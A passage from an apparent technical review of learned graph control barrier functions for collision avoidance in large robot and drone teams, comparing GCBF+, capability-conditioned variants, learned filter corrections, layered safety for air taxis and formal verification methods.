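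| Setting | Robots | Area or volume | Robots per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in two dimensions | 8 | 4 × 4 | 0.5 |
| Simple robots, no obstacles | 1,024 | 8 × 8 | 16 |
| Cars, no obstacles | 1,024 | 16 × 16 | 4 |
| Simple robots with obstacles | 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 1 |
| Training in three dimensions | 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 1 |
| Drones, no obstacles | 1,024 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Drones with obstacles | 1,024 | 12 × 12 × 12 | 0.6 |

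In the densest two-dimensional test, a robot has about 12 others within range if the robots are evenly spread. In training, it could never have more than seven, so the network has to extrapolate.

The safety rate is the share of robots that never collide during a run, and the success rate is the share that also reach their goals. GCBF+ kept more than 80% of robots safe in teams of over 1,000. A rate of 80% would mean about 205 of 1,024 robots collided. With up to 128 obstacles, GCBF+ had a success rate above 98%, but these teams were much less crowded, and the drone teams among them were even less dense than in training.

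The main reinforcement learner in the comparison was InforMARL, which subtracts a penalty for collisions from the reward. Nearly all its robots reached their goals at every team size, but many more collided as the team grew. GCBF+ had a success rate 44% higher with cars and 45% higher with realistic Crazyflie drones. Both figures appear to be differences in percentage points.

Among the filters that used hand-made barrier functions, the central ones became too slow beyond 32 robots. Decentralised filters with α = 0.1 were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer robots reached their goals. With α = 1, the filters often required more acceleration than the robots could produce, and safety fell. Another hand-made function accounted for braking limits and kept nearly 100% of simple robots safe, but the robots braked as hard as possible whenever the filter found no solution, so many never arrived.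 Zhang and colleagues simulated every robot's filter on one computer, which limited the decentralised tests to 256 robots.

GCBF+ also brought fewer robots to their goals as crowding increased. It relies on the simple controller to move robots toward their goals, and that controller cannot resolve deadlocks. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ to control its robots but omits obstacles from its team-size tests because of known deadlocks. Even robots that arrive may take much longer. In a team of 1,024 simple robots, about 90% arrived within ten times the number of steps the simple controller needed when it ignored collisions.

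Qin and colleagues' results are not directly comparable with these. They also tested up to 1,024 robots, but they enlarged the area to keep the density similar, and their safety rate is the share of time that robots are safe. A robot that collides in 1% of steps scores 99% on this measure and zero on the one used for GCBF+. A run of their method with 32 drones took about 200 seconds, whereas they estimate that an earlier method with a hand-made barrier function would take more than 70 hours.

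In hardware tests, six Crazyflie drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision. At 95% confidence, the true collision rate per trial could still be as high as 9%. The drones also avoided a drone that a person moved around on a tripod. A laptop computed all the commands.

### Robots that move in different ways

GCBF+ assumes that all robots move alike. But some wheeled robots can dodge sideways and a car cannot, so a robot may need to keep farther from some robots than from others. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the network 18 numbers for each robot, which describe how much it can change its velocity in every direction within a short time. These numbers depend on the robot's current speed.

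They also label states as unsafe before a collision happens. For two robots at distance d that must stay D apart, the label depends on

2d × (rate of change of d) + 2 × (d² − D²).

A negative value means two robots are approaching each other too fast. If the two vehicles in the earlier example close at 4 metres per second, the value is −40 + 42 = 2 at a distance of 5 metres and −32 + 24 = −8 at 4 metres. Training therefore labels the state at 4 metres unsafe, although the vehicles are still twice the minimum distance apart. In teams of 128 robots, these labels raised the success rate by 26 to 31 percentage points compared with the labelling rule in the GCBF+ code.

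Kim and colleagues trained on eight robots of four types in a 10 × 10 metre area. With 128 robots in a 22 × 22 metre area, 98.9% stayed safe and 95.2% also reached their goals. One or two robots per run still broke the separation rule. An adapted version of GCBF+ did much worse, particularly at reaching goals.

The description also helps with robot types that are missing from training. Kim and colleagues trained without car-like robots, then added them to teams of 128. The safety rate for these robots was about 42 percentage points higher than with methods that give the network only a label for each robot type. Across all tests with the new cars, the average safety rate was 86%, compared with about 98% when training included all the types. In the most crowded test with obstacles and robot types seen in training, 95.3% of robots stayed safe but only 82.3% succeeded.

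### Learning a filter's corrections

A barrier function can also correct a policy that already performs a task well. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, first trained a team with MAPPO to cover a set of landmarks, then froze its policy. A graph network learned to add a correction to each action:

final action = MAPPO action + λ × correction.

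Here λ is a fixed strength, not a Lagrange multiplier. During training, a safety filter calculates a safe action for each recorded state, and the network learns to reproduce the filter's correction. Dangerous states are rare, so the program stores them separately and draws a fixed share of each training batch from them. After training, the network computes corrections directly, without solving a quadratic program.

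| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| MAPPO with learned corrections | 3.3% | 82.9% |

The corrections removed about 90% of MAPPO's violations with little loss in task performance. Deng and colleagues describe the result as "zero-violation" safety, but their table shows a violation rate of 3.3%, and MACPO had fewer violations. The meaning of this rate is also unclear, because they define it as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which does not match the reported figures.

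The claim of zero violations would hold only if the network satisfied the barrier condition in every state. Training only reduces the average error on recorded states, so the network can still get a correction wrong when a robot needs one. Deng and colleagues also warn that a poor original policy may need frequent corrections, which could leave robots stuck in narrow passages.

### When safe distances conflict

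Even exact barrier functions can fail when more than two vehicles meet, as when a robot in a corridor has a neighbour approaching from each side. Suppose each neighbour is 3 metres away and drives towards the robot at 2 metres per second. If the minimum distance is 2 metres and α = 1, each gap may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. The robot would have to move away from both neighbours at 1 metre per second, which is impossible because they are on opposite sides.

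Here the neighbours could help by slowing to 1 metre per second, but aircraft have less freedom. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, simulate air taxis that must fly at 60 knots or more and can turn by only about 6 degrees per second. In one example, three aircraft start in positions from which any two could avoid each other, but the three still come too close even though they all try to keep their distance. They start in what control engineers call a leaky corner, a state that lies inside every pairwise safe set but outside the safe set for the whole group.

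Choi and colleagues calculate the barrier function for each pair of aircraft from the equations of motion instead of learning it. For each state, they find the greatest minimum distance that the two aircraft can maintain by cooperating, then subtract the required separation. The calculation took less than an hour on one graphics card.

The same calculation is impractical for three aircraft. Five numbers describe a pair: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each aircraft's speed. A third aircraft adds four more. If each number can take 50 values, a pair has about 310 million combinations and a group of three has about 2 quadrillion.

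Choi and colleagues therefore train the agents to avoid situations where constraints might conflict. They calculate a conflict range for each type of vehicle, beyond which a vehicle can stay clear of another whatever the other does. If a vehicle has at most one neighbour within this range, it can coordinate with that neighbour while the rest keep their distance. They prove this from one vehicle's point of view, so the other vehicles' manoeuvres may still interfere with each other, and the formal guarantee covers only pairs of vehicles.

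The method has three layers:

- A reinforcement learning policy chooses an action. During training, it receives a penalty when two or more neighbours are within the conflict range and at least one is approaching.
- A selection rule picks the neighbour with the lowest barrier value, which is the most urgent threat.
- A safety filter adjusts the action to avoid that neighbour.

For drones, the conflict range is 1 metre. Suppose two neighbours, 0.8 and 0.6 metres away, both approach at 0.5 metres per second. The penalty for each neighbour is how far it is inside the range, multiplied by its distance from the drone and its closing speed. This gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 and 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 0.20 in total. If only one neighbour were in range, there would be no penalty, because the filter can handle a single neighbour.

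The safety filter is off for the first half of training so that the agents can learn the task before being restricted. The required separation then grows gradually from zero to its full value.

In simulations with eight drones, the layered method had no near-collisions in 25 runs. With DG-PPO, which learns a graph barrier function without knowing the equations of motion, drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data. With a hand-designed barrier function, the figure was 8.8%. All three methods brought at least 93% of drones to their goals. The layered method had an advantage over DG-PPO because it used an exact model.

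The results for air taxis were less clear. The table shows average travel times and the share of recorded data in which aircraft were too close together.

| Scenario | Training | Travel time | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 aircraft merging into one route | No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% |
| | Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% |
| | Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% |
| 16 aircraft on crossing routes | No filter or penalty | 987 s | 0.058% |
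| | Filter only | 781 s | 0.129% |
| | Filter and penalty | 661 s | 0.056% |

Compared with training that ignored safety, the full method reduced travel time by a third in both scenarios. It also cut near-collisions by more than half in the merging scenario. At the crossing, near-collisions barely changed with the full method but more than doubled when training used the filter alone. In a test with three real drones, the full method finished the course in 13 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a policy trained without the filter.

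### Whether anyone has verified the learned functions

The theorems for GCBF+ and for mixed robot teams both assume a valid barrier function, and neither shows that training produces one. Garg and colleagues concluded in 2023 that learned barrier functions offer safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

If the training loss is zero, the barrier condition holds at the sampled states, at least as estimated from one time step to the next. It may still fail at states between the samples, which Qin and colleagues give as the main reason for their remaining collisions. They also prove a statistical bound on errors in new situations, but it applies only if these situations follow the same distribution as the training data. Changing the controller changes which situations occur, so they repeatedly collect new data with the latest controller to reduce this mismatch.

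Formal verification would have to show that the condition holds in every possible state. Zhang and colleagues did not attempt this for GCBF+ and called it "difficult, if not impossible". The calculation has to cover the barrier function, the policies and the movement of all nearby robots. A robot and its 12 neighbours, each described by four numbers, give 52 inputs. Splitting every input range into thirds, as in the earlier example of network verification, would produce about 6 × 10^24 pieces. The neighbours' actions also depend on their own neighbours, which adds more inputs.

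*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) addresses this cost by computing linear upper and lower bounds on a network's output.

In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) include formal verification in training, but for much smaller teams. For each agent, they train a policy, a barrier function and a function that proves progress towards the goal. A network verifier then searches for states that break the conditions these functions must meet. The program adds each counterexample and 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data, retrains and repeats the search until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

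One method splits the verification into one problem per agent, and was applied to four robots in formation and to a line of four vehicles. The program could run up to 100 rounds, each with up to 50 passes through the training data. It ran on a computer with a 24-core processor and two high-end graphics cards.

The verifier uses discrete time steps and a learned model of movement, so the conditions have to hold with a margin for the error from each. For example, with a time step of 0.05 seconds, the margin for timing might be 0.05 and the margin for model error 0.01, so dh/dt would have to exceed its usual limit by at least 0.06. Zhou and colleagues measure the model error on a grid of test points, so the proof also depends on the error being no larger between those points.

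Zhou and colleagues propose transferring proofs from small systems to larger ones by reusing verified networks wherever agents have the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours. But as written, their formal definition matches every agent in the new system with a different agent in the verified one, so a proof for four vehicles covers new systems of at most four.
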